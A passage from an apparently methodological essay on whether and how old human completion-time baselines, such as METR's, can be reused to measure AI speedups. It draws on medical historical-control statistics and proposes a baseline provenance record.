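Researchers could link several such studies into a chain. If one study compares no AI with model A, a second compares A with B, and a third compares B with C, multiplying the three speedups gives the speedup from C compared with no AI. This only works if all the studies use similar people, similar tasks and the same level of performance. Errors also build up. If each speedup is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 and the errors are independent, the product of the three is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. Researchers also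 have to run each comparison while the older model is still available.

A company deciding whether to upgrade its AI tools doesn't need a no-AI group. But measuring how much AI has sped up research in total through a series of comparisons requires the first comparison to include people who work without AI.

### Can an old no-AI group stand in?

A historical control group is most useful when the effect is much larger than any plausible difference between the old and new participants. Given METR's figure for the spread between people, if two groups of 16 each did the same task once under the same conditions, the ratio of their typical times could range from about 0.6 to 1.7 by chance alone. A historical control would therefore have been useless for detecting the 19% slowdown in METR's 2025 trial. A tenfold effect would be hard to explain by chance.

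Anthropic has published a comparison of the second kind. Its Frontier Red Team timed two human teams, one with Claude and one without, and later gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. On the four tasks that both teams completed, Anthropic reports total times of 361 minutes for the team without Claude, 181 minutes for the team with Claude, and 9 minutes 35 seconds for Opus 4.7.

The teams' times give a concurrent speedup of 2.0 from using Claude. With only one team on each side, that difference could easily come from the people rather than the AI. Measured against the stored times, Opus 4.7 was 37.7 times as fast as the team without Claude and 18.9 times as fast as the team with it. If experts were three times as fast as the team without Claude, the model would still be nearly 13 times as fast as the experts. The stored times therefore support the claim that the model is much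 faster on these tasks, but not a figure as precise as 37.7. The comparison also includes only tasks that both teams finished, which leaves out the tasks that gave people the most trouble.

A historical comparison is much weaker when the work has changed. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that code has the same quality, and the same length for a given purpose, as before 2025, applies standard economic models, and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

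The older period reflects work done with little help from coding agents, but a line of code isn't a fixed amount of work. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines for the same function, the eightfold increase in lines is only a fourfold increase in functionality. The staff and their projects have also changed since 2021, and it is too late to use random assignment to separate those changes from the effect of AI.

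The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes keeping the tasks fixed and omitting the no-AI group. Evaluators would estimate how long each task would have taken an unaided person in 2022, then time people using the latest AI. One example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), estimated at 80 hours. If 50 such tasks took an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost around $10,000, or up to ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. Having two or three engineers do each task would increase the cost.

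This is quicker than timing people for 80 hours, but the 80-hour figure is a guess, and any error in it carries over into the estimated speedup. The guess cancels out only when evaluators compare one model with the next, so the proposal would measure progress between models much better than it would measure total uplift. Measured no-AI times from an older study would be a better starting point than guesses, if the tasks are the same.

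METR's HCAST times could serve as a no-AI comparison group, because the tasks are repeatable and reviewers excluded people who broke the rules on AI use. An evaluator could recruit similar contractors, let them use current AI on the same tasks, and compare their times with the stored ones. The new participants would need the same instructions, a similar pay scheme and the same rule for failed attempts. Statistical methods can give an old group partial weight, but they work best when at least a few new participants also work without AI.

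The no-AI times from METR's 2025 trial are much harder to reuse. The developers chose their own issues and did each one once, so timing a second group on the same issues would require restoring the old code and finding people who know it equally well. The trial's forecasts might be more useful. Developers predicted how long each task would take without AI, so METR can check how accurate those predictions were for the tasks developers then did without it. Researchers could ask for the same kind of forecast in a new study and correct it for the errors found in 2025. This would work only if developers' forecasting errors have stayed the same, which is doubtful for people who have hardly worked without AI since.

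## Testing and adjusting an old baseline before reuse

Medical researchers have used historical controls, the counterpart of a reused human baseline, for decades. Comparing treated patients with patients from an earlier study makes a drug trial cheaper and quicker than recruiting a new control group. Statisticians have checked how often such comparisons give the wrong answer and developed methods to make them safer, which AI evaluators can adapt.

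### What went wrong in medicine

In the 1950s and 1960s, studies without random assignment suggested that anticoagulant drugs prevented 53% of deaths after a heart attack. Randomised trials later put the figure at 20%. Gore (1981), in *Assessing Clinical Trials*, notes that the bias was of the same order of magnitude as the drugs' effect. According to a 1996 analysis cited in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, studies of the cancer drug cisplatin for oesophageal cancer that used historical controls gave an odds ratio of 0.32, a large benefit. Randomised trials gave 0.96, close to no effect.

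Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982) compared trials using historical controls with randomised trials for six treatments. Of 56 trials with historical controls, 44 found the treatment better than the alternative, compared with 10 of 50 randomised trials. Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial, and the difference came mostly from the historical controls doing worse than the randomised controls.

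Patients who get the same treatment in consecutive trials can fare quite differently. The statistician Stuart Pocock looked at 19 such pairs of trials and found that survival differed at the 2% significance level in four of them. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one pair in 50. Testing Treatments, a guide to medical research, describes what seems to be the same analysis and reports that differences in death rates within pairs ranged from 24% better to 46% worse.

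Two American melanoma trials show how little researchers can rely on patients' recorded characteristics to detect the problem. The second trial began right after the first, recruited the same kind of patient and tested the same high dose of interferon against observation alone. Ibrahim, Chen and Chu (2012), in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, found that age, stage of disease and other recorded factors matched remarkably well. But the estimated cure rates, based on overall survival, did not:

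| | Observation only | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 25% | 40% |
| Second trial | 49% | 47% |

Interferon made no visible difference compared with the second trial's own controls, but it would have appeared to nearly double the cure rate if researchers had compared that trial's treated patients with the first trial's controls. Likewise, showing that old and new baseline participants have the same average experience is a useful check, but it doesn't show that they would take the same time.

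### Pocock's conditions for human baselines

In 1976, Pocock proposed six conditions that historical controls should meet before researchers combine them with a new control group. Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data*, quote all six. Most of them translate fairly easily:

| Pocock's condition for the old control group | Counterpart for a human baseline |
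|---|---|
| It received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same as the new controls | Same task versions, instructions, tools, pay and time limits |
| It took part in a recent study with the same eligibility requirements | Recent timings of people whom the evaluator recruited by the same criteria |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | Same rules for starting and stopping the clock, for scoring and for failed attempts |
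| Important patient characteristics have comparable distributions | Similar experience, specialisms and familiarity with the codebase |
| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | Same evaluator, platform and reviewers |
| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | No published solutions, new software libraries or changes in working habits that affect the times |

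Gore explains that the second condition requires an earlier study, not just earlier patients, because people tend to respond better to treatment in a trial than they ordinarily would. Programmers may likewise work faster when an evaluator records their screens and pays a bonus for speed. Times from a company's project records therefore aren't interchangeable with times from an experiment, even if the same people did the work.

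METR can meet the fifth condition when it reuses its own timings, but a company that uses METR's published times can't. Failing this condition doesn't rule out reuse. Few old data sets meet all six conditions exactly, so *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) replaced the pass-or-fail list with questions about how, and by how much, two studies differ.

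A bigger difference is that Pocock meant to add old controls to new ones. Gore insists that a historical comparison shouldn't replace a new randomised group. AI evaluators who reuse a baseline usually have no new participants, so they rely on the old ones more heavily than Pocock recommended, even if their baseline meets every condition.

The analogy also fails because random assignment can put a patient in either group of a trial, but it can't turn a baseline participant into an AI system. A new human group can only show whether the stored human time is right for people like them. The likely direction of the bias is also less clear than in medicine. General medical care tends to improve, so old controls often do worse than new ones, which makes the treatment look better than it is. Better tools similarly make old human times too long, but lost practice at working without AI makes them too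 short.

Evaluators can give exactly the same task to new people and compare the new times with the old ones. Doctors can't make an equivalent comparison, because no new patient has exactly the same illness as an old one.

### Timing new people on a sample of tasks

The most direct test of a baseline is to time new people on some of its tasks, as follows.

1. Restore the old task versions, instructions, scoring, pay and time limits. Change only what the claim requires. For a claim about professionals who use today's AI, for instance, the new participants should have today's AI.
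2. Draw tasks at random from each range of lengths. Picking tasks whose old times look too long would bias the result, because those times are often partly bad luck and the new ones would probably be shorter even if nothing had changed.
3. For each task, divide the new human time by the old one and take the natural logarithm.
4. Average the logarithms. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks.
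5. Convert the average back into a ratio, and multiply the old times by it.

In this hypothetical example, four people did each task originally and four new people have now done it:

| Old time (min) | New time (min) | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| 60 | 75 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| 150 | 60 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| 200 | 220 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 240 | 120 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
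| 300 | 450 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 180 | 0.45 | −0.80 |

The average log ratio is −0.425, and exp(−0.425) is 0.65, so the new participants typically needed about a third less time. The log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.59, close to the value expected from the spread METR found between successful attempts. The standard error is 0.59/√8 = 0.21. With eight tasks, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the average, which gives a ratio between 0.40 and 1.07.

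A speedup of 12 based on the old times becomes 7.8 after correction, with an interval from 4.8 to 12.9. The correction works better for an average over many tasks than for a single task, because the ratio varies widely between tasks.

The interval includes 1, but the data are equally compatible with old times that are two and a half times too long. An evaluator who only looked for a statistically significant change would miss this possibility and declare the old baseline sound. Gore writes, "Failure to establish bias is not proof that there is no bias." It is better to apply the correction and publish its interval than to treat the check as a pass-or-fail test.

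Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of attempts by spreading them across more tasks. With METR's spread and four old timings per task, 32 new attempts give a standard error of about 0.20 if four people do each of eight tasks, and 0.15 if one person does each of 32 tasks.

Both figures assume that every attempt comes from a different person. If the same four people did all eight tasks, a generally fast group would lower all eight ratios together, and the calculation above would not account for this. Suppose half the variance in METR's log times comes from lasting differences between people. With four new participants, those differences alone would contribute a standard error of 0.28, more than the 0.21 in the example. When the same people do several tasks, the evaluator should calculate the uncertainty by resampling people as well as tasks.

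A single correction also assumes that the ratio doesn't depend on task length. METR's small comparison of contractors with maintainers gives reason to doubt this. If the log ratios rise or fall steadily with task length, the evaluator needs a separate correction for each range of lengths, and probably more than eight tasks.

### Giving the old data less weight

Sometimes an evaluator has a few new timings and many old ones from broadly similar people, and doesn't want to discard either set. A power prior is a way to combine them that gives the old data less weight. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior describes what an analyst believes before seeing the new data. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as

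π(θ | old data) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a × π₀(θ)

- θ is the quantity to estimate, here the average log time people need for a task.
- L is the likelihood, which measures how well each value of θ fits the old data.
- a is a weight between 0 and 1.
- π₀ describes what the analyst believed before seeing even the old data.

The analyst then multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the new data, which keeps its full weight. A weight of 0 on the old data ignores the old participants, and a weight of 1 treats them like new ones.

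If log times follow a bell curve, the weight a scales the number of old participants. For n old participants with an average log time of m and a standard deviation of s, the likelihood of a true average θ is proportional to exp(−n(θ − m)²/2s²). Raising this to the power a multiplies n by a, so 20 old participants at a weight of 0.3 count as 6. *Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation* describes the same step as dividing the old variance by the weight.

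Suppose 20 old participants had a geometric mean of six hours on a task, six new ones had a geometric mean of four, and an AI system takes 30 minutes. With METR's spread of 0.78 and no other prior information, the results are:

| Weight of old data | Old participants count as | Human time | 95% interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 hours | 2.1 to 7.5 hours | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 4.9 hours | 3.2 to 7.6 hours | 9.8 |
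| 1 | 20 | 5.5 hours | 4.0 to 7.4 hours | 10.9 |

At a weight of 0.3, the old and new groups count equally, and the estimate is the geometric mean of six hours and four. The interval narrows as the weight rises, but it may become too narrow. If people today really need four hours, the old data make the estimate too high, and a weight of 0.3 removes only part of that error. New timings on a sample of tasks can correct a bad baseline, whereas a power prior only limits its influence.

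An evaluator cannot calculate from the old data alone that 0.3 is the right weight. Ibrahim and colleagues, two of whom introduced the method, prefer a fixed weight that the analyst chooses by how well the resulting model fits. Another version estimates the weight from how well the old and new data agree, but *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) notes that many later methods return to a single value based on how similar the two datasets are. When the researcher fixes the weight in advance, Harton and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other weights. An evaluator who picks the weight after seeing the speedups could choose whichever gives the most impressive claim.

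Harton and colleagues' own method weights each old participant in proportion to e/(1 − e), where e is the estimated probability that someone with that participant's characteristics belongs to the new study. In a human baseline, a former security engineer with e = 0.5 would get four times the weight of a recent graduate with e = 0.2. The method requires a record of each participant's background and can't adjust for characteristics that nobody recorded.

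Another option, test-then-pool, is to combine the groups fully unless they differ significantly. Gore writes that researchers must abandon historical controls that clearly disagree with the new ones. But with 20 old participants, six new ones and METR's spread, the test detects a difference only when the typical times differ by a factor of about two. It would not detect the 50% difference in the example.

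Hatswell and colleagues warn that none of these methods guarantees the usual 5% limit on false positives. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* makes the stronger claim that researchers who insist on strict control of false positives typically gain no statistical power by borrowing old data. Borrowing helps when the evaluator has good reason to believe that the groups are alike, and that reason has to come from evidence other than a few new timings.

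### Recomputing the claim under other assumptions

If new timings are unaffordable, an evaluator can still show how far the claim depends on the old ones. Suppose the stored human time is four hours and the AI takes 30 minutes, a speedup of 8. The evaluator lists the assumptions behind the four hours, replaces each with a reasonable alternative and calculates the speedup again:

| Alternative assumption | Speedup |
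|---|---|
| The participants were systematically slower or faster than the people in the claim, by a factor of 2.3 | 3.5 to 18 |
| The arithmetic mean replaces the geometric mean, adding 25% | 10 |
| The correction of 0.65 from the earlier example applies | 5.2 |
| The correction lies anywhere in its 95% interval | 3.2 to 8.6 |
| Someone spends 30 minutes checking the AI's work | 4 |

ErnestScribbler used the factor of 2.3 for an error as large as the spread between people. Dividing and multiplying 8 by this factor gives the range from 3.5 to 18. The range reflects a plausible error of about one standard deviation, so the true value could lie outside it. If the evaluator has timed a sample of the people the claim is about, the measured correction should replace this assumed range, because both address the same error.

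Multiplying several worst cases exaggerates the uncertainty. For independent errors, the logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms, so factors of 2.3 and 1.5 combine to about 2.5, while multiplying them gives 3.5. This method only works for errors that could go either way. If the participants spent an hour installing software that the company's staff already have, the evaluator should subtract the hour instead of widening the range.

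It also helps to calculate how wrong the stored time would have to be for the conclusion to fail. The claim that the AI is faster than people fails only if the stored time is more than eight times too long. The claim that it is at least five times as fast fails if the stored time is more than 1.6 times too long, which is well within the differences between groups of programmers.

### When adjustment fails

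To adjust an old baseline, an evaluator needs evidence that connects the old data with the new claim. If the evaluator has rewritten a task, a correction based on the unchanged tasks doesn't measure the effect of the rewriting. Hatswell and colleagues write that researchers may need to discard historical data if they can't reconcile differences in how the two studies measured outcomes. A human baseline could have this problem if a new scoring program requires features that the original participants didn't have to build. The evaluator can rescore any saved submissions with the new program, but still won't know how long people would have taken to add the missing features.

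*CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes most of its human baselines from published studies. Its version of one task differs from the original, so it bases two targets on the design of its own version. The paper describes a plan to test people on the CogArena platform for all ten tasks and replace every baseline.

Statistical adjustment also fails when the old and new participants barely overlap in relevant characteristics. If every old participant was a contractor who had never seen the code, weighting can't make their results represent those of maintainers, because the sample contains no maintainers. Hatswell and colleagues add that different entry rules can make studies incompatible. For example, some trials admit only patients who have survived a waiting period after their previous treatment. A baseline that includes only people who passed a difficult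 screening task has the same problem if the new participants didn't have to pass one.

If a task's time was estimated rather than measured, there are no participants to reweight. An analyst could treat the estimate as a very noisy measurement, but only if estimates aren't systematically too high or low. Timing people on a random sample of the estimated tasks would reveal an average bias, but only for tasks that people manage to finish, so the times for the hardest tasks would still be guesses.

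*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheap alternative that doesn't solve this problem. It estimates each task's difficulty from how often AI models succeed, uses METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time, and then predicts times for other benchmarks, including GDPval and SWE-bench Verified. If METR's times are all 50% too long, the predictions will be too. The predictions also aren't evidence that a task takes people a long time, because they are based on models' success rates. A task that is easy for people but hard for models would get a long predicted human time.

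### When to retire a baseline

An evaluator should stop using a baseline for claims about people in any of these cases:

- New timings differ greatly from the old ones and nobody can explain why.
- The original task version is lost, or so many tasks have changed that few of the old times still apply.
- The claim depends on whether participants used AI, and nobody knows whether they did.
- The baseline includes hardly anyone like the people in the claim.
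- The range of plausible speedups leads to opposite decisions, and no affordable adjustment would narrow it.

Old completion times from people who demonstrably worked without AI can still be the best available, so age alone isn't on the list. But the older a baseline is, the more changes the evaluator has to rule out.

Evaluators can still use a retired baseline to rank models if the tasks and scoring still work. They can also use it to spot a misleading new study. Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials*, recommend using historical series to cast doubt on new results. If the new controls did much worse than earlier patients, an apparent benefit of the treatment is probably a fluke. Similarly, suppose a small uplift study reports a fourfold speedup, but its no-AI group took three times as long as similar people did on the same tasks years earlier. The evaluator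 should suspect that the group was unusually slow before crediting the AI.

### Whether new timings are worth the cost

Four successful attempts at each of the eight tasks in the worked example would take roughly 100 hours in total. At the rate mentioned earlier of a little over $300 an hour, they would cost about $30,000, and failed attempts would add to that. Whether this is worth paying depends on how likely the result is to change a decision.

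Suppose a company is considering an AI agent with a claimed speedup of 8, and treats the factor of 2.3 as one standard deviation of the error. Buying an agent that is too slow would lose it $400,000. If the agent pays for itself at a speedup of 2, there is about a 5% chance that the purchase is a mistake, so even perfect timings would save only $20,000 on average. The company should buy the agent without timing anyone. If the agent pays for itself only at a speedup of 5, the chance of a mistake is 29%, and perfect timings would be worth about $115,000. Timings from eight tasks would be imperfect and so worth less, but they could still easily justify spending $30,000.

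Medicine makes a similar trade-off. Peto and Pike accept that historical controls may be enough if a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) found 45 approvals between 2000 and 2019, in selected fields outside cancer, where the American drug regulator accepted control data from outside the trial. The regulator usually did so because the disease was rare or serious, patients had few alternatives, or a placebo would have been unethical. Only 11% of the approvals used data from a previous clinical study, the closest counterpart to a stored human baseline.

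It may be impossible to time enough people on tasks that take months and need rare specialists, so similar flexibility may be reasonable for these tasks if the claimed speedup is very large.

Safety decisions need a different rule, because waiting for better numbers is risky. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards once a model works ten times as fast as its engineers, and the old baseline gives a speedup of 8. The plausible range is 3.5 to 18, so the model may already have passed the threshold. New timings could take weeks, and the company would be using the model without the safeguards in the meantime. It would do better to introduce the safeguards first and relax them if the new timings show that the speedup is well below ten.

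## What to report about where a baseline came from

An evaluator can't repeat an old measurement of how long people took on a task without a record of the original instructions, tools, pay and time limits. Readers need the same details to interpret a human result. For *HumanVQA*, people answered 960 questions about images under four viewing conditions. Of the 20 models tested, 13 scored higher than people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six scored higher than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

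Most benchmark reports don't let readers tell which kind of comparison they are looking at. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 of the 101 reports gave a human score without the number of participants. The V* benchmark has a published human accuracy of 98.95%, but *HumanVQA*'s participants never averaged more than 60.6% on a sample of its questions. They couldn't zoom in, which may explain much of the gap, but too little detail was published to confirm this.

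### What STREAM requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for how AI developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details for full credit. Three of the criteria apply to human baselines:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including an expert's field and education or experience | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely sampling bias |
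| Results | Summary statistics, such as the mean score | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences between the human test and the AI's |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available, such as internet access | How the evaluator motivated people, how long they actually spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

A developer that reuses a baseline has to put these details in its own report, even if another organisation tested the people and has already published a description. This rule is useful because readers of a company's announcement rarely look up the original paper.

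None of the three criteria covers the age of the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary group of 15 experts who had eight hours and internet access without AI tools, and were paid $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. The example is specific, but it has no date. A developer could follow it closely and get full credit for a five-year-old baseline without mentioning its age, the models already compared with it, or whether anyone had checked that it was still valid. Disclosing differences between the two tests would reveal that the task had been revised, but only if the developer knew.

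McCaslin and colleagues argue that human performance is a more static comparison point than the latest models' scores. They are right, since new models appear every few months, but human performance can change too.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three company reports published before the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human scores, so Reed and colleagues added them from other publications. Against those scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

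One of the six comparisons shows how easily a borrowed baseline can end up next to a different task. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about fixing problems in laboratory work, the experts had to identify every correct answer. Gemini took an easier version with a single correct answer per question. Reed and colleagues point out the mismatch in a caption. It could matter a lot, because OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, and o1 scored 59% and 35%. (The questions also differed slightly.)

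### What the guidelines for trials require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines four levels of transparency, and the confidence of a claim should depend on how many a study reaches. At the first level, disclosure, researchers report which open-science practices they followed and how. At the second, sharing, they make the data, code and materials available for others to use. At the third, verification, an independent party confirms that the shared material is complete and that the code produces the reported results. At the fourth, repeatability, other people rerun the analysis, try other reasonable analyses, and repeat the study with new participants.

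METR's time horizons reach at least part of the second level, since METR publishes its analysis code and data. This allowed ErnestScribbler to recalculate the horizons under other assumptions. Timing new people on the old tasks would be equivalent to repeating the study.

Under individual guidelines, researchers should state who was eligible, what setting people worked in, how many people they screened, enrolled and analysed, and the reason for every exclusion. They should also disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, which would be a good rule for baselines too.

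None of the 33 guidelines covers a comparison group from an earlier study, because the guidelines are for randomised trials and exclude benchmarks. Under one guideline, researchers should time-stamp "baseline data", but there the phrase means participants' skills and background before the trial starts.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends more generally that evaluators state what an evaluation is for and which uses it should inform. The people who collect a human baseline can't do this for claims that others will make years later, so whoever reuses the baseline has to do it.

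### A proposed provenance record

The record below is a new proposal and isn't part of STREAM, the trial guidelines or any other published standard. It documents baseline provenance, meaning who was timed, when, on which task version and under what conditions. It has 13 fields, nine of which form a minimum set:

| Minimum field | What to write | Distortion it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task version and changes since | Version or date, each later change, and whether anyone redid the changed tasks | Old times attached to new tasks |
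| Collection dates | First and last month | Better tools or lost practice since then |
| Recruitment, experience and context | Number of people, where they came from, their experience, and how well they knew the code or problem | Participants who are faster or slower than the people in the claim |
| Tools allowed, including AI | Products and versions, or "no AI" and how the evaluator enforced it | "Unaided" times that include help from AI |
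| Time limit and stopping rule | The limit, and whether people could give up | Missing slow attempts, which make the human time too short |
| Attempts, successes and failures | Counts for each task, with the reason each failed attempt ended | A human time based only on the strongest participants |
| Averaging method | Geometric mean, ordinary mean, median or best attempt | Different speedups from the same attempts |
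| Measured or estimated | One or the other for each task, and who made the estimate | Guesses that look like measurements |
| Checks made before reuse | New timings and their results, or "none" | Old times that no longer hold |

A full record has four more fields:

| Additional field | What to write | Distortion it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and instructions | Rates, bonuses, and what people were told about speed | People who rushed, worked slowly or left early |
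| How time was measured | When the clock started and stopped, how it treated breaks and unattended hours, and who kept it | Reading, waiting or misremembered hours counted as work |
| Scoring threshold | The pass mark and how the evaluator chose it | People and models held to different standards |
| Models since compared | Each model, with its date, setup and budget | Training aimed at the tasks, or a better-equipped AI |

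Each minimum field can change a conclusion, and most take only a few words to report. Pay also matters, but it is in the full record because nobody can yet say how much it affects human completion times. STREAM likewise requires pay only for full credit.

The people who collect the baseline can fill in most of the record once, and anyone who reuses the baseline adds later task changes, new models and checks. For a large suite, the counts and the "measured or estimated" labels belong in a data file with one row per task, because a total doesn't show which tasks have only estimates.

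The entry for a missing detail about the baseline should be "unknown" if nobody recorded it, or "withheld" if the evaluator knows it but won't publish it. Readers can't tell from an empty field which of the two applies.

### The record for METR's original suite

The table below fills in the record for the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues and includes later changes announced by METR. "Not stated" means not stated in that paper, which refers readers to separate papers on HCAST and RE-Bench for more detail.

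| Field | Reported | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Task version and changes since | 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR removed 15, revised 53 and added 73 | Whether anyone redid the revised tasks |
| Collection dates | None, though METR released the data in March 2025 | All dates |
| Recruitment, experience and context | Professionals with about five years' experience, mostly from top-100 universities, with little context. METR employees did the SWAA tasks | Number of people and how METR found them |
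| Tools allowed, including AI | Same as the agents' on HCAST, with some AI tools banned. AI allowed on RE-Bench | Which AI tools were banned or used |
| Time limit and stopping rule | Eight hours on RE-Bench. Pay for up to eight hours on HCAST, where people could give up | Whether anyone could continue on HCAST without pay |
| Attempts, successes and failures | 286 successes in 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and 236 in 249 on SWAA | How many attempts failed for each reason |
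| Averaging method | Geometric mean of successful times. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours | – |
| Measured or estimated | 148 tasks with human attempts, 21 with estimates | How far off the 21 estimates might be |
| Checks made before reuse | Simulated errors in the human times, and a comparison with maintainers on a few internal tasks | Any repeat timings by new people |
| Pay and instructions | Bonuses for success and for beating others' times. Instructions generally the same as the agents' | Hourly rate and size of the bonuses |
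| How time was measured | On METR's platform, with screen and audio recordings. A separate web app for SWAA | Whether breaks counted |
| Scoring threshold | A target score for each HCAST task. On RE-Bench, the average score of people who worked seven to nine hours | Most of the target scores, since most tasks are private |
| Models since compared | 33 by January 2026 | – |

Other sources fill some of the gaps. Witkin's essay gives the number of HCAST participants (140) and describes how METR found them. METR's results page adds that participants were asked to work as quickly as possible. It also has a dated list of the models METR has added, which includes a March 2026 correction to a curve-fitting mistake that affected the published horizons. Anyone quoting an older horizon needs to know about that correction, even though it didn't change the human times.

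The paper is among the better-documented cases, and METR could complete most of the minimum set by adding dates and the number of people. Filling in the record also reveals inconsistencies that are easy to miss in a long paper. The main text reports 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) on HCAST and RE-Bench together, while an appendix reports 286 successes in about 460 attempts (62%) on HCAST alone. The most likely explanation is that the larger total includes RE-Bench attempts, which had no pass mark and so couldn't count as successes. If so, 62% better measures how often people completed an HCAST task.

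The ambiguity is more serious for the longest tasks. Of the tasks of eight hours or more, METR counts six as timed in the original suite and five in the larger one. These match the number of RE-Bench tasks given in the paper's appendix (six) and in METR's March 2026 analysis (five), although the number in the paper's main text is seven. If these are the same tasks, METR has no measured completion time for any task of eight hours or more, because the eight hours on RE-Bench is a time limit. Labeling each task's time as either measured or a fixed limit would settle the question.

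### A speedup claim with its provenance

The trial guidelines include a template that helps with rewriting vague claims, such as OpenAI's claim about the speed of GPT-5.2. Its slots cover the people and tasks, the AI condition, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison, the period, and the limits of generalisation. If the human times come from the GDPval paper, as seems likely, the claim could read:

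GPT-5.2 Thinking produced outputs for GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as experienced professionals reported doing the same work. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and reported spending an average of 6.7 hours on each public task. Nobody timed them, and OpenAI hasn't said when they did the work or whether they used AI. The speed ratio includes outputs that judges rated below the professional's (29.1% of comparisons) and leaves out the time people need to check the model's work.

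To fill in the missing details, OpenAI would have to confirm the source of the human times, state how many tasks the ratio covers and add an uncertainty interval. It could also calculate the speedup only for outputs that judges rated at least as good as the professional's.

Even a headline can include the most important qualification, as in "more than 11 times as fast as experts' own estimates". This wording keeps the original number without implying that anyone timed the experts.

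METR's statement that agents are typically several times faster than people is harder to rewrite, because the agents' times are unpublished and there is no number to label with the baseline's source.

### The burden on evaluators

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write model reports under intense time pressure. Evaluators also have plenty of advice already. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies of evaluation practice, and reporting and transparency was the most common theme. Another checklist might go unread, so it would be better to add the missing fields (dates, changes since and checks before reuse) to the baseline section of a standard such as STREAM, which already covers much of the rest and has a three-page template.

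Recording where a baseline came from takes little time compared with collecting the timings. METR's participants spent 2,529 hours on their attempts, so even a full working week on the record would add less than 2%. Reconstructing a record years later is harder because staff leave and files disappear. In that case, it is reasonable to spend a day looking and then enter "unknown" for anything not found.

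Partial records are also worth having, because most provenance fields are useful without the others. A collection date, for example, is useful even if nobody remembers what participants were paid. The trial guidelines argue against partial adoption because their requirements depend on each other. For instance, studying differences between subgroups is of little use if the sample is too small.

Evaluators may also worry, with some reason, that openness invites criticism. Witkin's case against METR relies partly on details that METR's own researchers published, and critics have much less to work with when a benchmark comes with no details. When a minimum field is missing, readers can reduce this unfairness by widening the range of speedups they consider plausible instead of assuming that nothing went wrong.

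### Participants' privacy

A detailed record could identify participants, especially when an evaluator recruits a few specialists from one professional network. STREAM's imaginary expert group includes two virologists, and in a real study their colleagues might well identify them. Being known as the slowest participant, or the one who gave up, could embarrass someone or even harm their career.

Most fields need only group figures, such as the number of people and the range of their experience, but some analyses need to link attempts by the same person. For example, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger participants did the harder tasks. A random code for each participant, listed with the task, time and result, would probably be enough for that test, without names, employers or recordings. Someone who knows which tasks a colleague did could still work out the colleague's code, so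 evaluators with very small groups may have to share the data only with researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

Consent is easiest to arrange at the start. The trial guidelines recommend letting participants agree to some uses of their data and refuse others. If participants in an old baseline never agreed to share their individual results, the evaluator can publish totals and ask an independent organisation to check the unpublished results. Similarly, when information would be dangerous to publish, STREAM allows the developer to show it to a third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

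### Leaking tasks into training data

Evaluators who keep their tasks private, as METR mostly does, can still publish a provenance record, because the record doesn't need to include the text of the tasks or anyone's solutions. It does need to show whether the people and the model got the same version. Evaluators can show this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if any character in the file does. If the hash published with the human times matches the one published with a model's results, the task files are the same. A hash can't detect changes outside the files, such as edits to a Wikipedia page that participants have to look up.

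Describing changes takes more care. An entry like "the scoring program now accepts answers in either format" reveals very little, but a list of every requirement that people missed could serve as a study guide. Even general descriptions carry some risk, since developers can use them to build similar exercises.

Readers also need to know roughly what the tasks are like. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example question, which carries much less risk of contamination than releasing the whole benchmark. For a human baseline, the evaluator could publish one retired task with its instructions, its scoring program and the times of everyone who attempted it. Models may then learn that task, so it should no longer count towards their scores.
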